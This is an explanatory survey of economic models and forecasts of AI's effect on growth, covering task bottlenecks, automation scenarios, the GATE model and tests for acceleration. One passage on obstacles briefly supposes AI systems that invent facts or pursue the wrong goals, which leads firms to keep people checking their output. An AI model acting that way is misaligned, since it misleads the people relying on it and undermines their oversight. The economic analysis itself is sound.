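In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while spending shifts to industries that improve slowly. Suppose 100 people make shirts and cut hair, each shirt or haircut takes an hour, and customers want one haircut for every shirt. Fifty people do each job. If a machine lets people make shirts ten times as fast, the economy can produce 82% more of both, with 91 of the 100 people cutting hair. A second tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because shirts already take so little labour. Unless haircuts also become faster, output can never be more than twice its original level.

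Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, because haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts even though barbers are as good as ever. Productivity rose quickly in farming and, in many countries, in manufacturing, and both sectors' share of the economy fell.

### Why automation can leave growth steady

In an early model of automation, published in 1998, the economist Joseph Zeira combined tasks in Cobb-Douglas form, so automating more of them raises capital's exponent and thus its share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth per person is 1.5% when capital's share is one-third and 3% when it is two-thirds. In this model, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

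Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, resolve the conflict by making tasks complements. People do a fraction u of all tasks and machines do the rest. The income of machines relative to that of workers is then

machines' income / workers' income = ((1 − u) / u)^(1/σ) / (K / L)^((1−σ)/σ)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one. Automation reduces u and so raises the machines' share. But machines also accumulate, which makes their products cheap and lowers their share, as happened with the shirts.

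These two forces can balance. If firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the growth rate of output per person eventually equals that fraction divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth indefinitely, without any other technological progress. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of income, because their work is essential and scarce.

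Research can follow the same pattern. The economist Matt Clancy gives a simple example in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. In his example, invention requires many tasks, and each takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced researchers move to the remaining ones, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so growth stays the same even as research becomes more automated.

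### What perfect machines would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. They divide all tasks into two groups. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^(−p) = a × Y₁^(−p) + b × Y₂^(−p), where p = (1 − σ) / σ

Y₁ is the output of the unchanged tasks, Y₂ is the output of the tasks that machines will perfect, and a and b are weights. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of spending. If Y₂ becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, and the total loses the share s that people used to spend on those tasks:

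new Y^(−p) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−p)

Raising both sides to the power −1/p gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula works like a calculation of travel time. If a driver spends 2 minutes of a 100-minute trip waiting at traffic lights, removing the lights would let them make only about 2% more trips in the same time. Similarly, software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so machines that were infinitely productive in software would raise GDP by about 2%.

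A more ambitious case covers all work that a person could do remotely on a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that goes to such work, so s is one third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making this work infinitely productive raises GDP by only 19%. The gain is much larger when σ is close to one.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | GDP if machines perfect software (s = 2%) | GDP if machines perfect half of all labour (s = one third) |
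| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1% higher | 19% higher |
| 0.5 | 2% higher | 50% higher |
| 0.75 | 6% higher | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 20% higher | 38 times as high |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work, doubling the labour available there, the 19% gain would rise to about 48%. Building more machines for the tasks that machines already did would increase the gain further.

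Estimates of σ are indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of the elasticity between capital and labour, which they treat as an upper limit on σ because firms can also respond to prices by automating new tasks. They cite a literature survey that argues for an average of 0.3, and newer studies that find values of 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Across that range, the gain from perfecting half of all labour runs from 39% to a fifteenfold increase. The evidence that tasks are complements is therefore fairly good, but it is not precise enough to show whether the gain would be modest or enormous.

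### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation and research reinforce each other. New ideas improve machines, firms assign more tasks to the better machines, and the higher output pays for more research. They set σ to 0.3 and assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5% a year.

In the first run, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the rate that Jones and Tonetti infer for American business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

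In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Each run has three versions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep a few, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first run, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years, although growth eventually explodes in one and falls to 0.5% a year in another. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be little evidence of which outcome to expect.

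In the version where the human share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which is roughly

F = (rate at which people improve + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / current growth rate

Growth explodes if F is above one. If F is below one, growth settles at F / (1 − F) times the growth rate of the population. F is 0.95 in the first run and 2.06 in the second. With the population growing by 1% a year, an F of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes far longer than a century to get there. The 19% figure is also sensitive to F and to population growth. An F of 0.9 would give 9%, and growth would die away if the population were constant.

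Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect something in between. The faster path begins at twice the actual American growth rate, so the economy is clearly not on it yet. Bayesian Investor, who attended a talk by Jones in 2026, describes another version, in which growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

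### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Both runs rely on relationships from a period when each machine could do only particular jobs, and Coey doubts that those relationships will hold for AI. In the simulation, a new idea improves machines at every task, but real firms have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that limit production. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers. Their numbers would grow with investment, directly easing the shortage of human labour.

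Besiroglu argues that earlier machines automated small parts of a process and needed expensive changes to everything around them. AI that could do whatever a person does might take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces more easily.

Clancy answers that the incentive to automate bottlenecks has long existed. Wages and research spending rose throughout the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up. He thinks explosive growth would require either much faster automation or the automation of everything. Besiroglu largely agrees but expects AI to meet that condition, so they disagree mostly about how fast automation will proceed.

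The equation for relative incomes shows how much speed is necessary. Once machines do most tasks, their share of income holds steady or rises only if

fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year ≥ (1 − σ) × growth of machines per worker

If machines per worker grew by 30% a year and σ were 0.3, firms would have to automate 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about 12 times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, and five times their estimate for the American computer industry. If σ were 0.7, 9% a year would be enough. The finding by Davidson and colleagues that bottlenecks need not prevent a growth explosion likewise depends on tasks being automated fast enough.

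Growth also depends on whether automation slows down as fewer human tasks remain. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that machines are perfect at whatever they do, and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at 2% a year. If they take over 1% of the original tasks each year, growth is 2% at first and 4% when half the tasks are left. It reaches 23% in the year when the share of tasks left to humans falls from 10% to 9%. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore see strong bottlenecks as a reason to expect late, sudden growth if full automation is possible at all.

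The weak-links argument is convincing when it implies that AI that did half of all tasks, or even most of them, might raise growth only slightly for years. It is much less convincing as a limit on growth once the share of tasks done by humans approaches zero. The faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti ends in explosive growth because that share approaches zero.

### Large gains without full automation

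Even if people always kept some tasks, the one-time gain from automating the others could be large. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate this gain assuming that machines have unlimited capacity at automated tasks and that all other inputs move to the remaining tasks. The third column below converts their results into years of growth at 30%.

| Tasks that only people can do | Rise in output if σ is 0.33 | Equivalent years of 30% growth | Rise in output if σ is 0.71 |
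| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 8-fold | 8 | 128-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 13 | 3,200-fold |
| 5% | 89-fold | 17 | 36,000-fold |

These gains look far larger than 19% partly because machines do more of the work and because displaced inputs move to other uses instead of standing idle. They would count as explosive growth only if they arrived quickly, since an eightfold increase over 40 years adds just 5.3% a year.

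Assuming unlimited AI capacity is also optimistic. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, though more and better chips would raise that number.

### Nine reasons it might not happen

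Erdil and Besiroglu also assess nine arguments against explosive growth, assuming AI can do most or all human work. They judge how likely each one is to block growth of 30% a year.

| Kind of limit | Argument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Social | AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | Unlikely |
| Social | People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
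| Technical | Automation takes many decades | Unlikely |
| Technical | Research becomes much harder | Very unlikely |
| Physical | Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely |
| Physical | Laws of physics cap output | Very unlikely |
| Historical | Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Statistical | Official figures miss the increase | Unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives. They rate each of nine obstacles as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it, but the combined risk is substantial. As an illustration, if "unlikely" meant 15%, "very unlikely" meant 5% and the obstacles were independent, the chance of avoiding all nine would be only 36%. They expect the obstacles to be related, because AI powerful enough to overcome one would probably help with the others, and this raises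 the chance of avoiding them all.

How much slow automation limits growth depends on how long the transition lasts. If output increases 10,000-fold over 80 years, it grows by about 12% a year. The same increase would have to happen within 35 years for growth to average at least 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition, because computing power and software improve quickly. They admit that automating physical work might take longer, since general-purpose robots may need a great deal of data and research.

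They find little evidence that statisticians would overlook an acceleration. One study they cite estimates that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. Revisions to GDP figures also show little consistent bias. But these checks come from a slowly changing economy, so they are weaker evidence about one in which most products are new.

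### Regulation, safety and human preferences

Governments could restrict large training runs, ban unsupervised AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright rules to keep data away from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last for decades across the world. Better software and cheaper chips keep reducing the cost of training, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance, and the economic and military rewards for defying the limits would be huge. The two expect regulation to slow AI but not stop it, much as arms control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

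Their historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that it can't restrict the technology's use at home, because a hospital that secretly replaced its doctors with machines would soon be found out.

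Many rules that could limit acceleration already exist. Clancy lists planning permission, environmental reviews, clinical trials, approval for autonomous aircraft, and licences for professions from medicine to plumbing. He expects governments to adapt these rules to advanced AI eventually, but slowly, because the changes must go through democratic politics. Besiroglu answers that the potential gains would create unusual pressure for reform. He also fears that AI could weaken democratic control, because the owners of AI systems would depend less on workers.

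Unreliable AI could have much the same effect as regulation. If systems invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, firms will keep people to check the output and make important decisions, and those tasks will remain unautomated. Erdil and Besiroglu find it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth if a quarter of all tasks still needed people and σ were about one third, but they consider both figures pessimistic. A serious accident could also bring stricter rules. Jones warns that weak links may increase the danger, because damage to one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

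People may prefer that a human do some tasks even when machines do them better. Computers have long played better chess than people, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers might insist on a person for 5–10% of current tasks. Automating the rest could still raise output by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.7, which they consider realistic.

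The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) puts more weight on consumers' preferences and limited time. Machines can already pour coffee, but richer customers still pay for baristas, whose wages rise with the rest of the economy. People also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what machines produce. This is a reason to expect spending to move towards human services as other things become cheap, but it does not cap output at any particular level as long as people keep finding new things to want.

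### Many small delays

Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%, even if AI can do most or all human tasks. He defines explosive growth as income per person rising about 20% a year for at least a decade. He argues that "a billion little bottlenecks", different in each industry, would hold growth back, rather than any single obstacle.

A shortage of raw materials would limit some industries, and a shortage of data would limit others. Many jobs have no written record from which a machine could learn, so a robot might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops and diseases take time to develop, and rocket tests take time to run. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, AI on one side might cancel out AI on the other. Industries without such obstacles could improve enormously, but their products would then become cheap and the industries would make up a smaller share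 of GDP, as Baumol's argument implies.

Besiroglu, who started the debate at 65%, thinks abundant AI could shorten many of these delays. Engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. Simulations could replace some experiments, and AI could get more information out of the rest. Parallel tests waste resources, but a much richer economy could afford that. He also argues that a scarce material is a serious limit only if it is vital, has no substitute and cannot be produced in much larger quantities.

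Clancy calls these replies speculative, and for now most of them are. But his own list of delays has a similar weakness, because he does not estimate how long each would last or how much of the economy it would affect. Besiroglu ends by suggesting that any probability between 25% and 75% is reasonable. They still disagree partly because Clancy distrusts growth models applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain, while Besiroglu thinks past accelerations make another one plausible enough to take the models seriously.

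### The pace of organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in the technology will. They describe AI as transformative, so their claim is more about the speed of its effects than their eventual size. The paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

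*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so patients benefit sooner only if someone redesigns the trials. Neely sees the same problem inside companies, where approval chains, procurement rules and professional habits often delay the use of AI more than limits in its abilities do. Some of those rules prevent serious mistakes, and managers may not know which ones until they have removed them.

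Evidence from migration also suggests that a worker's surroundings matter a great deal. The Foundation for American Innovation essay notes that when people move from poor countries to the United States, the gap between their wages and those of Americans immediately shrinks by at least 40%. The migrants have the same skills as before but work with better technology and institutions. On this view, adding millions of AI workers would achieve much less if an economy's institutions stayed the same. This is less of a concern for rich countries, where AI workers would start with the technology and institutions that benefit migrants.

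The history of electricity supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument, since factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. AI might spread faster if it could help firms reorganise, or if new firms built around it displaced older ones. Neither would do much to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or a change to a licensing law, which only a legislature can make.

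## Projections of AI's effect on growth

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Part of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things. The lowest is an average addition to US total factor productivity growth over ten years, while the highest is the total growth rate of world output once machines have taken over most work. Someone who expects AI to have little effect on growth for a decade and a large effect afterwards could accept both.

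The rest of the gap is real and comes mostly from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, how quickly, and whether the gains will fund further automation.

### Four numbers multiplied together

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He relies on Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect of a small cost saving in one activity on the productivity of the whole economy. If an activity makes up 10% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%. For AI, the calculation is

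TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and get a result almost ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu's inputs | Aghion and Bunel's inputs | Range Aghion and Bunel consider |
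| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

The published version of Acemoglu's paper has a slightly lower total of 0.66%. That is less than American businesses gained in 2025 alone.

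The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of the tasks that language models could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel use a study that scores human abilities instead of tasks and measures a share of work, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Exposure is therefore a judgement about what AI might do, and the choice of definition can triple the estimate.

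Aghion and Bunel's argument about profitability is stronger. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth adopting in that share of suitable tasks at current costs. Keeping the figure at 23% for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. The profitable share reaches about 50% within a decade if AI's cost falls by 22% a year, as computing costs had been doing, and about 80% if it halves every year.

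The estimated savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu combines a 40% gain for people doing professional writing with a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel use the 25% gain that the customer service staff reached after a few months, and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu leaves out the programming experiment because its task was so narrow.

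### What has changed since those experiments

All of these inputs describe systems that existed by 2023: chatbots, tools that suggested replies or code, and image recognition. In the experiments, a person did the job and AI helped. AI agents now finish some jobs alone, including almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them in October 2026. In such cases, the labour saving could be far above 27%.

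Whether Acemoglu's estimate implies rapid growth depends more on the share of work that AI takes over than on how much AI saves on that work. Even if AI removed the entire labour cost of every task it took over, his other inputs would give a TFP gain of only 2.6% over ten years.

Acemoglu expects that share to stay small because he distinguishes between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, depend on context, and it may take a long time to learn whether the decision was right. He therefore thinks even 0.66% could be too high, since the experiments mostly covered easy tasks. AI Frontiers explains that his critics see difficulty as a continuum, with AI managing harder tasks as developers train larger models. Recent progress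 supports the critics on tasks that a computer can check, but it is weaker evidence about hiring or nursing.

Other estimates of this kind fall between Acemoglu's and about two points a year. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* also accounts for likely adoption rates and the links between industries, and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points of annual TFP growth. Goldman Sachs projects 1.5 points of productivity growth. An Anthropic estimate based on how people use Claude, quoted in *AI Economics* (2026), is 0.7 to 1.8 points.

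Aghion and Bunel also take a shortcut by assuming that AI will affect productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. But this method assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether AI resembles electricity.

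None of these methods could detect a new growth mode, because they calculate a one-time gain and spread it over ten years. Aghion and Bunel say that growth would fall back once every firm had adopted AI. They leave out AI's effect on research, which they think could raise growth permanently, though they cannot estimate by how much.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a richer model to the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the paper. Anthropic benefits if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects, and its data on Claude supply one of the model's starting values. The paper presents its conclusions as the authors' own.

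In the model, about 62% of workers have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, and AI can take over or assist with their tasks. AI does not affect the tasks of other workers, such as electricians. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
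| Share of that work people actually do with AI or hand to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
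| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year, labour would earn 60% of income and unemployment would be 3.8%.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The one-tenth figure is a rough judgement from surveys of firms. Multiplying the 1.4% by the labour share and the assumed productivity gains implies that AI had already raised American TFP by 0.25% to 0.4%, around half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. Even in the modest scenario, the gain passes his ten-year total by 2030.

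The extreme scenario requires the share of work involving AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Its productivity assumption is less extreme. Field trials and leading firms show smaller gains than Anthropic researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude, so Korinek and colleagues start with about a quarter of that estimate (on a logarithmic scale).

### Where the 32% comes from

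TFP rises in these scenarios for much the same reason as in Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario, multiplying a labour share of 0.6 by 0.30, 0.40 and a logarithmic gain of 0.45 gives a rise of about 3%. GDP rises by more than twice as much because automated work needs machines, and higher returns encourage people to build more of them, which adds to output.

In the extreme scenario, extra capital accounts for most of the additional GDP, which is the hardest part to believe. Capital is normally worth 3.5 years of output in the model, so a stock 56% larger requires extra capital worth about two years of output. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of each year's GDP, on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that the world market can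 finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. Foreign savings would help, but if investment fell far short, GDP would also be far lower than the scenario projects.

In that scenario, workers as a group would receive almost none of the extra output, since their total income would be only 0.5% higher than without AI. Wages would be 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and about a third higher in other jobs, because labour there would have become relatively scarce.

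This mechanism alone also could not sustain growth of 15% a year for long. In the model, AI already does almost half of the cognitive work by 2030, and there are no robots to take over the rest of the economy. The projections end in 2030 largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

The model cannot produce hyperbolic growth either. Research spending rises with GDP, and the resulting ideas make people more productive, but they do not automate more tasks or improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, though Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound. Both lead authors have co-written other models in which research can make growth explode, including the one behind the six-year simulation. The omission of that feedback here therefore reflects the paper's short horizon more than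 a settled view that it is unimportant.

The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. The 15% figure follows from a particular set of assumptions, and the paper gives no reason to think those assumptions are more or less likely than the modest ones.

### When automation pays for more automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes a feedback loop that the previous calculations lack. Investment in computing leads to more capable AI, which automates more tasks and raises output, part of which pays for more computing.

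First, investment funds chips and research into better hardware and software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only new chips. The model combines the number of chips, their quality and the quality of the software into a single measure, effective computing power.

Developers use some of that computing power to train larger models, which can do more tasks:

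share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

Here s is the share automated at the start, C is the effective computing power behind the largest model, C₀ is the amount at which further automation begins, and T is the amount needed to automate everything. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in computing power automates another quarter of the tasks not yet automated at the start. Letting a model work longer on a task can partly make up for less training.

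The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks. These workers, people, other capital and natural resources together produce output. A single planner divides that output between consumption and investment to make consumption as valuable as possible over time.

In the main scenario of Epoch AI's model, investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model was released. The world can automate most tasks within two decades, and growth during that period is roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% when somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks are automated.

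GATE's early surge in growth is compatible with the weak-links argument. The model's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6. At that value, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that perfect machines in 30% of tasks would raise output by about 73%. If displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks and other capital kept pace, output would rise to about two and a half times its old level, as it would after five years of growth at 20%. The early surge can therefore be a large one-time rise in output that happens quickly, and growth stays high only if automation continues.

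Potlogea and Ho also tested three frictions: AI companies invest less because they fail to capture the full value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

### How much weight GATE can bear

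The model's dates are much less credible than its mechanism. Its default path has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, when the largest announced projects were around $500 billion. Accounting for uncertainty and for research value that investors don't capture lowers initial investment only from 24% of world output to 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may instead see obstacles that the model leaves out.

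Epoch AI's model leaves out some of those obstacles. It assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can replace people even in physical work, which in practice would also require robots. It also ignores possible shortages of training data and slow adoption by firms. Other simplifications could make its projections too low. The model omits technological progress outside AI, and it does not allow software to improve itself explosively while the rest of the economy grows at a normal pace.

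Epoch AI recommends treating the results of its GATE model as a description of how the model's parts interact rather than as a forecast. The results are useful evidence that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent fast growth if automation is fast. The speed of automation in the model follows from an assumed link between computing power and the tasks that can be automated, so the results are poor evidence that automation will be fast.

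### Putting probabilities on explosive growth

In 2021, before ChatGPT and the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a chance of over one third that it would then lead to growth of 30% a year, and multiplied the two.

For the first number, he had several estimates of when AI would match human abilities. AI researchers surveyed a few years earlier gave about a 30% or 60% chance of full automation by 2080, depending on how the question described it. His colleague Cotra estimated a chance of about 70% by the same date, based on the computing power that such AI might need. His own comparison with earlier technologies gave 15%. The second number was a personal judgement about bottlenecks.

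AI's progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first part of Davidson's estimate, the chance that such AI is developed this century. A reader who now puts that chance at 90%, but keeps Davidson's one in three for the second part, would arrive at 30%. The second part remains as disputed as it was in Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate.

Economists were much more sceptical in the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find. Every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. The organisers showed respondents growth data for the twentieth century but did not mention AI or the acceleration over earlier millennia. An average below 5% also doesn't rule out a late burst of growth, because 72 years at 2% followed by eight years at 30% would still average less than 5%.

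In a survey from August 2026 for Korinek and colleagues, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 adults from the American public directly about AI, including when it would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Morning Consult also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

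The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. They also expected it to save about a third of the time on suitable tasks. When the researchers put the median answers into their model, the result for 2030 was close to the substantial scenario.

The researchers did not ask respondents about GDP, so this is not a public forecast of growth. They also took every other setting from the substantial scenario, which helps to explain why the result is so close to it. Respondents were deeply split, which the medians do not show. About 30% expected no time savings even on the tasks that suit AI best, while 49% thought such tasks would take half as long or less.

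### The same share of tasks, very different growth

When AI has taken over about 30% of tasks, Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is an extra 0.68 percentage points of growth a year, while growth is 15% in the extreme scenario and over 20% on GATE's default path. Aghion and Bunel allow ten years for the change and count only its direct effect on productivity. In the extreme scenario, most of the change happens in less than four years, the gain on each task is doubled, and a huge amount of capital is added. In GATE, the gains are also reinvested in further automation.

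The disagreement is therefore about speed and investment as much as about what AI can do.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI takes over or assists with | 4.6% | 30% | 4%, 12% or 30% | Eventually all |
| Elasticity between tasks | Has no effect on the estimate | Has no effect on the estimate | 0.5 | About 0.6 by default |
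| Feedback through research | None | None in the estimate | Weak, and does not improve AI | Improves chips and AI software |
| Physical work | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | Automated without robots |
| Time horizon | Ten years | Ten years | To 2030 | Until full automation |
| Result | 0.07 points a year of extra TFP growth | 0.68 points a year of extra TFP growth | US growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the year to 2030 | World growth of about 6–60% a year during automation |

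## Tests for acceleration in current statistics and asset prices

An economy entering a faster growth mode should show signs of it long before growth reached 30% a year. Productivity growth would stay high for years rather than quarters, and a rising share of income would go to the owners of machines. Interest rates should rise even earlier if investors saw the change coming.

### Nordhaus's tests

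The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in 2018, designed a set of tests for such signs. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he models an economy with a fixed number of workers, machines that become 10% more effective every year, and an elasticity of 1.25 between the two. Because machines are substitutes for workers, their share of income rises towards 100%, and growth approaches

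growth = machines' rate of improvement + saving rate × output / machines

Output per machine keeps rising, so growth speeds up without limit. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Wages also rise faster and faster, although workers' share of output shrinks.

The table gives his results for the United States and the latest evidence. The last row comes from an earlier draft. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes that draft. The recent prices come from *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff.

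| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear: close to one | Most estimates are below one |
| Faster productivity growth | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | No: TFP grew 0.8% in 2025 |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes: almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes: 47.3%, a record |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | No: capital grew 2.7% in 2025 and output 2.6% |
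| Information technology a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Probably: investment in it is growing very fast |
| Fast TFP growth outside information industries | No | No broad sign |
| Investment goods getting cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing pace | No | No: memory chips have become more expensive |

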